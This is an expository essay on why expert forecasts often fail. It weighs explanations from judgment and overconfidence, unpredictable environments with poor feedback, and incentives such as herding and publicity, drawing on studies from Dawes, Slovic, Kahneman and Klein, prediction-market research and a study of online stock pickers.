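Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, and equal weights beat both. In three of the four cases, equal weights also beat a regression fitted to some of the outcomes and tested on others. Regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per variable before its weights become reliable, whereas an equal-weights rule has no weights to estimate. Dawes concluded that the skill lies in knowing which variables to look at and then how to add them.

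The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges' figure covers only 23 students, all of whom the admissions committee had already accepted. The committee would have rated most of them highly, so its ratings would have varied too little to predict much. The judges who predicted grades were students themselves, not experienced admissions officers.

In a study closer to economic forecasting, 43 loan officers each looked at 60 firms and tried to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They sorted 74% of the firms correctly, slightly better than the 72% for formulas fitted to their judgments. Dawes described this as the only published exception he knew of to the finding that such formulas beat the experts they copy. But when another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, which had some extreme values, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. Ranking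 the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities sorted 80% correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. Dawes pointed to that ratio after the results were known, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

Dawes's argument still has supporters. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes Dawes's rule for judging whether a couple is happy, which is to subtract how often they fight from how often they have sex. In the original data, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy ones did not. The rule was right for 95% of the couples, compared with 71% if every couple had been called happy. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further than most, and recommend that experts sometimes hand their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

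### How real skill can lose to the base rate

Inconsistency makes forecasts less accurate, but it alone does not explain why an expert would do worse than a base rate. An expert with an accuracy of 0.38 has skill, but can still score worse than the base rate by making bold forecasts, as the pundit in the Brier-score example did.

Suppose growth in a country varies around its average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of two percentage points. Someone who forecasts the average every year will have an average squared error of 4. An economist whose forecasts vary as much as growth does, and correlate with it at 0.38, will have an error of about 5. If each of her forecasts had been in the same direction but only 38% as far from the average, her error would have been about 3.4, lower than the error from always forecasting the average.

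An economist whose forecasts are this bold needs a correlation with outcomes above 0.5 to do better than always predicting the average. Hers is only 0.38, but the formula fitted to her forecasts reaches 0.54. The judgment explanation therefore needs both inconsistency, which lowers the expert's skill, and excessive trust in her own judgment, which stops her from moderating her forecasts to allow for that lower skill.

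### More information, more confidence

The best-known evidence that experts trust their judgment too much comes from racetrack betting. Paul Slovic showed eight experienced handicappers, people who rate horses' chances, 88 facts from a typical chart of past performance, such as the jockey's record and the weight a horse would carry. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want. He then predicted the first five horses in each of 40 disguised past races four times, with more of his chosen facts each time.

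With five facts, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing in a field of ten, and they were 19% confident on average. Collins reports in *Additional information* that with 40 facts they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence rose above 30%. All eight became more confident, while three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same.

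Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), which reproduces an extract from Slovic's 1973 talk, reports that their rankings changed considerably, and changed more when they had more facts. In the terms of the lens model, the extra information made their judgments less consistent, which may have cancelled out any benefit from having it.

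Eight people is a small sample, but other studies found the same pattern. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges with varying experience of psychology the life history of one man, in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality, on which guessing would have scored 20%. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

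*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies. In one, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from the teams' statistics, without knowing which teams they were. With six statistics about each team, their accuracy was 63% and their confidence was 68%. With 30 statistics, accuracy rose to 67% and confidence to 79%, so the gap between them grew from five points to 12 (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011).

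Familiar information can make judgments worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) found that fans who knew the teams' names earned less from real bets than fans who did not, yet believed the names had helped them.

Some psychologists argue that much measured overconfidence is a statistical artefact, but this objection is weaker here because the handicappers judged the same races at every step. A much larger set of forecasts poses a stronger challenge. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions about world events. The volunteers' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate as information came in, and they were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

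Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of information people received. As the deadline for a question approaches, news makes the answer clearer, which justifies greater confidence. Slovic's handicappers had already received the five facts they valued most, so by their own judgment the later ones were less useful. The tournament volunteers also practised for months, and their forecasts were scored. The laboratory studies show that people give too much credit to additional detail when the outcome is no nearer, which is a narrower finding than the claim that knowledge breeds overconfidence.

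### Where the excess confidence comes from

This misplaced trust could come partly from the habit of looking for confirming evidence. A football fan with six statistics has to face the one that contradicts his hunch, but with 30 he can find plenty that support it. Intelligence analysts are prone to the same error, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from a CIA book on analysis. They like to think that they build a picture from the evidence, but they typically form the picture first and then choose evidence that fits it. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who have one favourite theory, are an extreme case.

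People also judge a forecast by how coherent its story is, and a coherent story can rest on very little evidence. If two economic indicators are unrelated to each other and each has a correlation of 0.4 with next year's growth, the best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.57 with growth. If the indicators have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best combination reaches only 0.42, because the second indicator mostly repeats the first. Yet an economist will feel more confident when the two consistently agree, a bias psychologists call the illusion of validity.

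Experts have a poor idea of how they reach their conclusions. In one experiment that the Center for the Study of Intelligence describes, stock analysts predicted the long-term price rise of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield, then explained how much weight they gave each figure. Formulas fitted to their predictions gave a more accurate account of those weights than the analysts did. Experts in such studies believed they were weighing many factors, when a few largely determined their judgments. People who think they have weighed a dozen factors will trust their answer more than people who know they relied on two.

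Experts then keep this confidence partly because their memories are selective. Dawes noted that people easily remember the case that defied the formula, such as a student with unremarkable test scores who went on to earn a doctorate, and forget the many that followed it. Some judgments are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and get one. In hindsight, people also misremember their own forecasts, as many of Tetlock's experts did. Dawes recommended that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and keep the records.

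### When an expert should overrule the formula

Meehl did not think that people should always follow a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because a broken leg is too rare to be included in it but its effect is obvious.

Experts too often treat a case as an exception to a statistical rule. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror supported physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they were reluctant to use it, partly because they were overconfident in their own intuition.

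Overruling a yes-or-no formula helps only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. This equation was wrong 23% of the time, so an expert would have to find cases in which it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as usual. If she overruled it in 20 cases out of 100 and had no special ability to spot its errors, she would turn about 15 right answers into wrong ones and correct about five. Accuracy would fall from 77% to 66%.

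Some experts do judge well when to adjust a computer's forecast. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could make such adjustments. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, perhaps because staff made them when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion. Small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it, which suggests that optimism influenced the changes.

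These results fit the judgment explanation but also show its limits. Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same facts in numerical form. Economists, journalists and political analysts are seldom restricted to such facts. Economists, for example, can use their knowledge of current conditions, which helps them forecast inflation better than statistical models do. Many political questions have neither an agreed list of measurable facts to put in a formula nor enough past cases to test one.

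The explanation is also less convincing where formulas predict poorly. Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models were perfectly consistent, yet they could not beat a forecast of no change. The lens-model equation multiplies consistency by predictability, so greater consistency adds little accuracy when outcomes are hard to predict. If the best formula has a correlation of only 0.1 with the outcome, the expert in the earlier example has an accuracy of about 0.06, and perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.09.

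## Second explanation: many events are hard to predict and experience teaches little

When even the best formula barely predicts an outcome, an expert's inconsistency cannot be the main reason she fails. The environment explanation starts from such cases. It holds that some events give too little advance sign of their outcome for anyone to forecast them well, and that people develop skill only where events follow regular patterns and they soon find out whether they were right. An expert on coups or share prices may have neither regular patterns nor quick feedback, and could work for thirty years without improving.

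### Where experts become skilled

The best-known statement of the claim about learning is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. They reported that after several years of discussion they agreed on most of the issues that matter.

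Kahneman and Klein had started from very different experiences. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and seldom needed another. Other researchers in his field found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

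Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People who fight fires or care for sick infants have both. For long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices, the available cues are nearly worthless. Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but play enough of them to learn which bets make money over time.

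People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends largely on the kind of task. The table shows how he sorted the professions, according to Kahneman and Klein.

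| Experts did well | Experts did poorly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, court judges, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

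Most of the successful experts judge things that don't change during the examination, and they see similar cases repeatedly, while most of the unsuccessful ones have to predict what people will do. Political and market forecasters resemble the unsuccessful group, which includes intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.

The contrast may be partly due to who did the research. Shanteau noted that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, while cognitive psychologists had studied fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers who admire expertise usually compare professionals with the best of their peers, whereas sceptics compare them with the best formula. A psychologist can be much better than a novice but less accurate than a formula. However, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise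 develops only under particular conditions.

### How much there is to predict

Kahneman and Klein infer from the consistent failure of Tetlock's experts that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

That conclusion is too strong. Statistical models beat Tetlock's experts on the same kinds of question, so the past contained some useful information that the experts failed to use. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* also points out that the experts' accuracy fell less over longer horizons than people often claim. Some things are predictable decades ahead. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes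 slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

Sport is a better example of events that are hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 paper by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, compared ways of forecasting American football. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* quotes its results for games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The typical error was 15.1 points for a rule based only on which team was at home, 13.5 for a rule that also used the teams' past results, and 13.0 for a prediction market. Everything else the traders knew, including injuries and tactics, reduced the typical error by another half a point.

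The same article compares sport with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best forecasts had Brier scores of about 0.21 in sport and 0.12 on Metaculus, improvements of about 0.04 and 0.13 over always forecasting 50%. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would get those scores if every favourite had a 70% chance in sport and an 86% chance in geopolitics. But many geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month, so part of the larger gain on Metaculus comes from easier questions rather than insight.

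Nobody knows how close these forecasts come to the limit. The best existing forecast shows only that at least that much is predictable.

### Ten calls and four hundred

Unpredictable events also make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose each event in a series has a 60% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 60% every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25.

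The perfect forecaster does better by 0.09 whenever an event happens and worse by 0.11 whenever it does not. Her average lead is 0.01, the same as that of someone who rightly differs from a market by ten points, so she too needs about 400 events to distinguish it from luck. Over *n* events, luck typically moves the average by 0.1 divided by the square root of *n*, which is 0.005 for 400 events. The usual standard for ruling out chance is an observed lead at least twice that size. She has only about an even chance of meeting that standard with 400 events, and would need about 750 for a four-in-five chance.

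Few pundits have a record of that length. The table shows what happens after ten calls, adding a pundit who says 90% each time.

| Forecast for events with a 60% chance | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating a constant 50% over ten events |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | n/a |
| 60% | 0.24 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 17% |

After ten predictions, the perfect forecaster will score worse than the know-nothing more than a third of the time. The overconfident pundit will beat them both if eight or more of the ten events happen, which is about one time in six. Luck matters even more if the predictions are related, as ten predictions about the same war would be.

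We can learn more from ten forecasts about a pundit's overconfidence than about their skill. If the pundit is justified in being 90% confident in each forecast, four or more of the ten will fail only about one time in 80. A client who sees four failures can therefore be fairly sure that 90% is too high, but still can't tell whether the pundit knows anything.

*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that ranks pundits by the success rate of their predictions, adjusted for the length of their record. It uses the Wilson score, which is in effect the low end of the range of success rates that fit the record. Eight correct calls out of ten give a score of 49%, while 70 out of 100 give 60%. Tabarrok ranked first, ahead of Bryan Caplan, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Tabarrok advised readers to treat the numbers with caution because some of the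 entries were really comments on current events.

A single miss shows even less. Before polls opened in Israel's October 2026 election, traders on Polymarket gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%. The first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, and Israelinfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* called the forecast a failure, but events with a 27.5% chance happen more than one time in four.

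These numbers also limit how fast forecasters can learn from experience. A meteorologist who forecasts rain every day gets 400 results in 13 months, while an economist who forecasts growth once a year gets about 40 in a career.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who judge their own uncertainty well. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined thousands of forecasts of the chance of rain by meteorologists in Chicago and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

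Brier's forecasters in 1950 had been badly overconfident when they called rain likely. The atmosphere had not become simpler in the meantime, but US forecasters had been routinely giving the public rain probabilities since 1965, and each day brought a clear result. Better computer models also helped, and Brier's series was short, so this suggests but does not prove that feedback improves calibration. Experiments with training and scoring test the idea more directly.

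Weather also gets harder to predict further ahead. As a rule of thumb, the US weather agency, NOAA, says a five-day forecast is accurate about 90% of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80%, and a forecast for ten days or more only about half the time. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is no longer useful, and most meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Beyond that, a forecaster can still give the usual chance of rain for the time of year.

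Kahneman and Klein note that meteorologists predict temperature and rain better than hail. They call such uneven ability "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions.

### Patterns that traders remove

Share prices, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. If shares reliably rose every January, traders would buy in December, and the rise would move to December and then disappear. Any pattern that is public and easy to trade on tends to disappear in the same way. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a nurse's intuition about an infant more than a trader's intuition about a stock.

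In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested dividend yields, interest rates and other variables that academics had proposed for predicting how much more US shares would return than safe investments. An investor using only the data available at the time would have forecast no better with most of the models than with the historical average, the same kind of rule that strategists struggle to beat with their year-end targets. Goyal and Welch later tested 29 newer variables with Athanasse Zafirov, using data up to 2021. More than a third of these no longer worked even on the full set of past data, and half of the rest forecast poorly, though a few held up.

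Some of these patterns were probably never real. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables that published studies had used to pick shares. Average profits were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. Flukes in the original data could account for the first drop. The further drop suggests that investors read the studies and reduced the profits by trading on them.

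This makes the lessons of experience unreliable. A fund manager may spend ten years learning that a strategy works, only for other investors to be catching up by then. Other managers succeed by luck, and Kahneman and Klein say that the financial industry has many people with an illusion of skill.

### A million collective forecasts

In the largest recent test of how well people predict events, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The forecasts covered 12 fields over ten years and looked from a few hours to several years ahead. According to *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), the main result was that events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

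The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because they better distinguished events that would happen from those that would not.

An early draft of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". But good calibration does not show that events are predictable, because a forecaster who always states the base rate is also well calibrated. The early forecasts show that the crowd had a roughly accurate sense of how little it knew. The published abstract concludes more cautiously that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

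The average also hides errors in some important fields. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found larger errors by examining each field and time horizon separately, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50%. By Le's estimates for Kalshi, a political contract trading at 70 cents between a week and a month before the result had a true chance of about 82%. Prices of weather contracts in their last hour were too extreme, and a price of 70 cents meant a true chance of about 64%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. Le's data are less extensive than the number of trades suggests, because the trades cover 327,000 contracts, many of which depend on the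 same event.

### Why not say "I don't know"?

The difficulty of predicting events explains why forecasts are inaccurate, but not why forecasters are overconfident. A forecaster who cannot tell whether a coup will succeed can still be well calibrated by giving the base rate for coups. The overconfident pundit's expected score on the 60% events is 0.33, of which 0.24 is unavoidable and 0.09 comes from saying 90% instead of 60%.

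Similarly, nobody could expect finance chiefs to know next year's stock return, but they could have looked up how widely past returns had varied and given ranges to match.

Forecasters often don't find out how wrong they were. Open Philanthropy looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most were too vague to check or gave no probability. One forecast from 1964, for example, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent of these forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results.

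Poor feedback can explain why overconfidence lasts, but not why it is so common, since forecasters who never see their results could just as easily be too cautious. Kahneman suggests that professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, which rightly makes them confident, and then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, for instance, and wrongly assume that she can tell whether its shares are cheap. This fits the economists who are too cautious about the current year and too sure about the next one. But it describes people misjudging their own abilities, so it relies partly on the judgment explanation.

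Traders in prediction markets face the same uncertain future as expert forecasters. In five of the six fields Le studied, Kalshi's prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50%, the opposite of the economists' error. An unpredictable future therefore does not always produce overconfident forecasts. A market price combines many views, though, so individual traders may still be overconfident. Le suggests that in politics, large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and pull the price towards the middle.

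Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence. They attribute this partly to clear feedback and partly to the direct consequences of being wrong. A television pundit whose forecast about a war five years away is wrong will probably face no consequences, even if the war was predictable.

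## Third explanation: forecasters are rewarded and noticed for things other than accuracy

Most forecasters have an employer, a reputation or an audience to look after. The incentive explanation is that these give them reasons to publish something other than their best estimate. Those worried about their jobs may stay close to the consensus, while those who need publicity may prefer a forecast that nobody else has made. Audiences can also reward less accurate forecasters even when every forecaster is sincere.

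### Wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager who cares about his reputation can benefit from copying other managers and ignoring what he knows. According to Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011), the key assumption is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, and to be wrong together when something unpredictable happens. Employers who know this will judge a mistake less harshly if others made it too.

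The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Suppose two economists predict in turn whether growth will rise or fall, and both outcomes are equally likely. Half of all economists are able, but nobody knows which half, including the economists. Able economists all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. The others see evidence that is no better than a coin toss. The table shows how likely the second economist is to be able once everyone knows the outcome, assuming both report what they see.

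| The second economist was | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

An economist's rating suffers most when he is wrong and the other economist is right. Suppose the second economist's evidence contradicts what the first has already said. If he reports it, he is as likely to be wrong as right, so his rating will average 33% afterwards. If he copies the first economist, employers who realise he would have copied whatever his evidence showed learn nothing about him, and his rating stays at 50%. So he copies, and nobody else learns of his evidence.

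Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that people can gain by copying others even if able people's evidence has nothing in common. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains that a forecaster can also gain by moving towards the conventional view when there is no particular rival to copy. Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, an economist's private research points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%, and clients who assume she is honest can infer that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look a point too high. If she publishes 2.5%, clients will infer that her research pointed to 3%, the growth she expects, so she can expect to seem better informed than she is.

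Clients who realize this can no longer take her figure literally. If she cares only about her reputation, they can trust her to reveal whether her research points above or below 2%, but not by how much, so her wish to look like a good forecaster makes her forecast less useful to them.

Studies reviewed by Marinovic and colleagues found that less experienced stock analysts herd more, perhaps because they still have reputations to earn. But a novice may follow the consensus because she rightly trusts it more than her own judgment. Forecasts can also cluster without herding, because forecasters with little private information will honestly publish similar numbers. Tests of whether analysts herd at all have given mixed results.

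Herding may help explain why economists so rarely predict recessions a year ahead. A forecaster who predicts a recession that never comes stands out more than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. This could affect IMF economists too, since they have reputations to protect even though they have no banking clients. But herding pulls forecasts towards the conventional view, so it cannot explain why some experts make extreme forecasts.

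### Right alone

Economic forecasters can also gain from making unusual forecasts. *Business Week* used to run an article, with a photograph, about the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. *The Wall Street Journal* did something similar, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for its winner. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the worst forecasters, who might then have stopped taking part. An economist with an unusual forecast therefore had a chance of becoming famous if it was right and little risk of public embarrassment if it was wrong.

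Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out how forecasters would respond to such prizes. Suppose 100 economists all believe there is a 10% chance of a recession next year. Each has to predict either a recession or no recession, and those who are right share a prize worth 1. If all 100 predict no recession, each can expect to win 0.9 ÷ 100, or 0.009. An economist who switches to predicting a recession can expect to win 0.10, eleven times as much, because she would have the whole prize to herself. Others will then switch too, until switching no longer raises their expected winnings.

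| Economists predicting a recession | Expected prize for each of them | Expected prize for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

The balance comes when 90 economists predict no recession and 10 predict one. Newspaper readers would think the profession disagreed, although all 100 economists believe the chance of a recession is 10%. The ten who predict a recession have published a forecast they think is 90% likely to be wrong. If readers score every prediction as a certainty, the economists' expected Brier scores would average 0.18, twice the 0.09 they could expect if they all said 10%.

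The same reasoning works for forecasts of a number, such as growth. If only publicity matters, the share of forecasters choosing each figure will equal the probability of that figure. If employers also care about accuracy, the number of forecasters choosing a figure that lies *x* points from the average expectation is proportional to

*f*(*x*) ÷ (*k* + *r* *x*²),

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of that figure, *r* is the importance of accuracy relative to publicity, and *k* is a constant that makes the numbers add up to the whole profession. The larger *r* is, the more closely forecasts cluster around the average. The forecasters who depend most on publicity end up at the extremes.

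Laster and colleagues checked this against 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organizations made for *Blue Chip* between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay closest to the consensus, and independent consultants, who need to attract clients, to stray furthest. The consultants' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. Banks were also close to the consensus. The consultants had the largest errors, and they erred in both directions, so they were not simply more optimistic.

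These economists could have been more accurate by copying the consensus, which beat 37 of the 38 most regular participants over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first ten years, but none of them did so in the next nine. Overconfidence could also explain why forecasters departed from the consensus, but it would not by itself explain why consultants' forecasts differed from it twice as much as those of industrial companies. However, the type of employer accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Consultants may also have sincerely held unusual views, which researchers can test by comparing signed forecasts with anonymous ones.

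Forecasters who are asked for probabilities still have a reason to exaggerate if only the winner is rewarded. Stating her true belief gives a forecaster the best expected Brier score, but it isn't the best way to beat her rivals. If nine rivals all give an event a 60% chance, a tenth forecaster who also says 60% can expect a tenth of the prize. If she says 61%, she wins all of it whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Her rivals then have a reason to change their forecasts too. According to LeCompte in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that such competition leads rational forecasters to state extreme probabilities, which looks just like overconfidence.

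Investment contests can reward the same behaviour. Stanek simulated the M6 competition and found that a team with no ability to pick investments could raise its chances of a top place by adjusting its portfolio to the current ranking. A trailing team needs a portfolio unlike the leader's, because earning the same returns as the leader would keep it behind. The portfolios teams actually submitted fit this pattern.

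Some forecasts may be poor because the reward for making them is too small to justify much work. A forecaster who contributed to *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey from 1986 to 2000 wrote in the Cato Institute's *Where forecasting went right* that the forecasting, which he compared to target practice, paid nothing, so he rarely spent more than a few hours on it.

Concern for reputation moves forecasters towards the consensus, while competition for publicity moves them away from it. Marinovic and colleagues find that forecasters report honestly only when the two pressures exactly cancel. Almost any pattern of forecasts fits one pressure or the other, so this explanation is convincing only when researchers say in advance who faces which pressure, as Laster and colleagues did. Publicity also cannot fully explain overconfidence, because Tetlock's experts were far too sure of themselves even though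 they took part anonymously.

### Big hits, bad forecasters

Prizes for the best forecast also affect which forecasters the public listens to. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

Suppose an extreme event, such as a sudden jump in inflation, happens in 5 quarters out of 100. A careful forecaster, who predicts one only when the evidence is strong, makes four such predictions and is right twice. A reckless forecaster, who reacts to every hint, makes 40 and is right three times. The reckless forecaster has more famous successes but also 37 false alarms to the careful forecaster's two, so anyone who counts only the successes will choose the less accurate forecaster.

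Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts of interest rates and inflation from *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six of them, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

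In the last period studied, the most accurate forecaster was Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who had expected high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Three years is a short record, and the six hits came from a single analyst. Denrell and Fang think bold forecasters overreact to what they see. Laster and colleagues would expect some of them to be bold on purpose, because the *Journal* gave its winner an article. Under either explanation, a client who follows the latest winner does badly.

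A bold forecaster could still be worth hearing if missing a disaster does far more harm than preparing for one that never comes. A homeowner might put up with 20 false fire alarms to catch one real fire. But the forecaster's clients need to know how many false alarms to expect, and the press seldom reports that. An article on the website Big Think criticized the *Journal* for writing about the winners of its 2012 ranking without mentioning their earlier records, although a different forecaster finishes first almost every year.

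A lucky streak can also make a forecaster famous. During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus named Paul appeared to pick the right result eight times in a row. In *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, Gardner suggests that a human pundit with Paul's record would have been offered book deals and well-paid speeches.

### The most popular stock pickers

Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, compared the skill of online stock pickers with the size of their followings. They analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 stock pickers on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They estimated that 28% were skilled, 17% had no skill and 55% had negative skill, meaning that following their advice was worse than ignoring it. An investor who followed the skilled group would have earned up to 2.6% a month more than the shares' risks would justify, while one who followed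 the group with negative skill would have lost 2.3% a month.

An algorithm had classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about a share. The researchers then measured the share's return over the next 20 trading days, minus the normal return on shares with similar characteristics. People got credit if the share beat that normal return after a positive post or fell short of it after a negative one. The average person's result was −0.67% a month.

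These raw results were too noisy to show who was skilled. The margin of error (one standard error) on each person's result averaged 4.35 percentage points, several times the size of a typical result. Still, about 20% of the results were significantly different from zero at the 5% level, compared with the 5% or so expected if nobody had any skill, good or bad, so some people really were better or worse than others.

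Kakhbod and colleagues therefore treated each person's result as true skill plus luck, and used the spread of that person's results to estimate how much luck to expect. They assumed that some people had positive skill, some had none and some had negative skill, and found the mixture that best fitted all 29,475 results. They then used that mixture to calculate the chance that each person belonged to each group.

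Their estimates imply that even an impressive record is weak evidence of skill. If someone's tips beat the market by 3% a month, with a margin of error of 3 points, there is only about a 42% chance that the person is truly skilled. The chance of negative skill is about 38%, because so many people on the site have it. The 28% figure is an estimate of the share of all the stock pickers who are skilled, but fewer than 3% were unambiguously so.

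Skilled people had fewer followers than the rest. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, after the period covered by the posts, so followers had time to learn who was worth listening to. Skilled people also posted less often and tended to go against recent price movements and the mood on the site. People with negative skill posted more optimistically, favoured shares that had just risen, and were most optimistic at about the time prices peaked.

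Individual habits only modestly predicted skill. Someone who posted ten times as often was about three percentage points less likely to be skilled. But followers could see all these habits and still favoured the worse advisers. A July 2026 summary by the Swiss Finance Institute, *Finfluencers under the Microscope*, attributes popularity mainly to frequent and entertaining posts.

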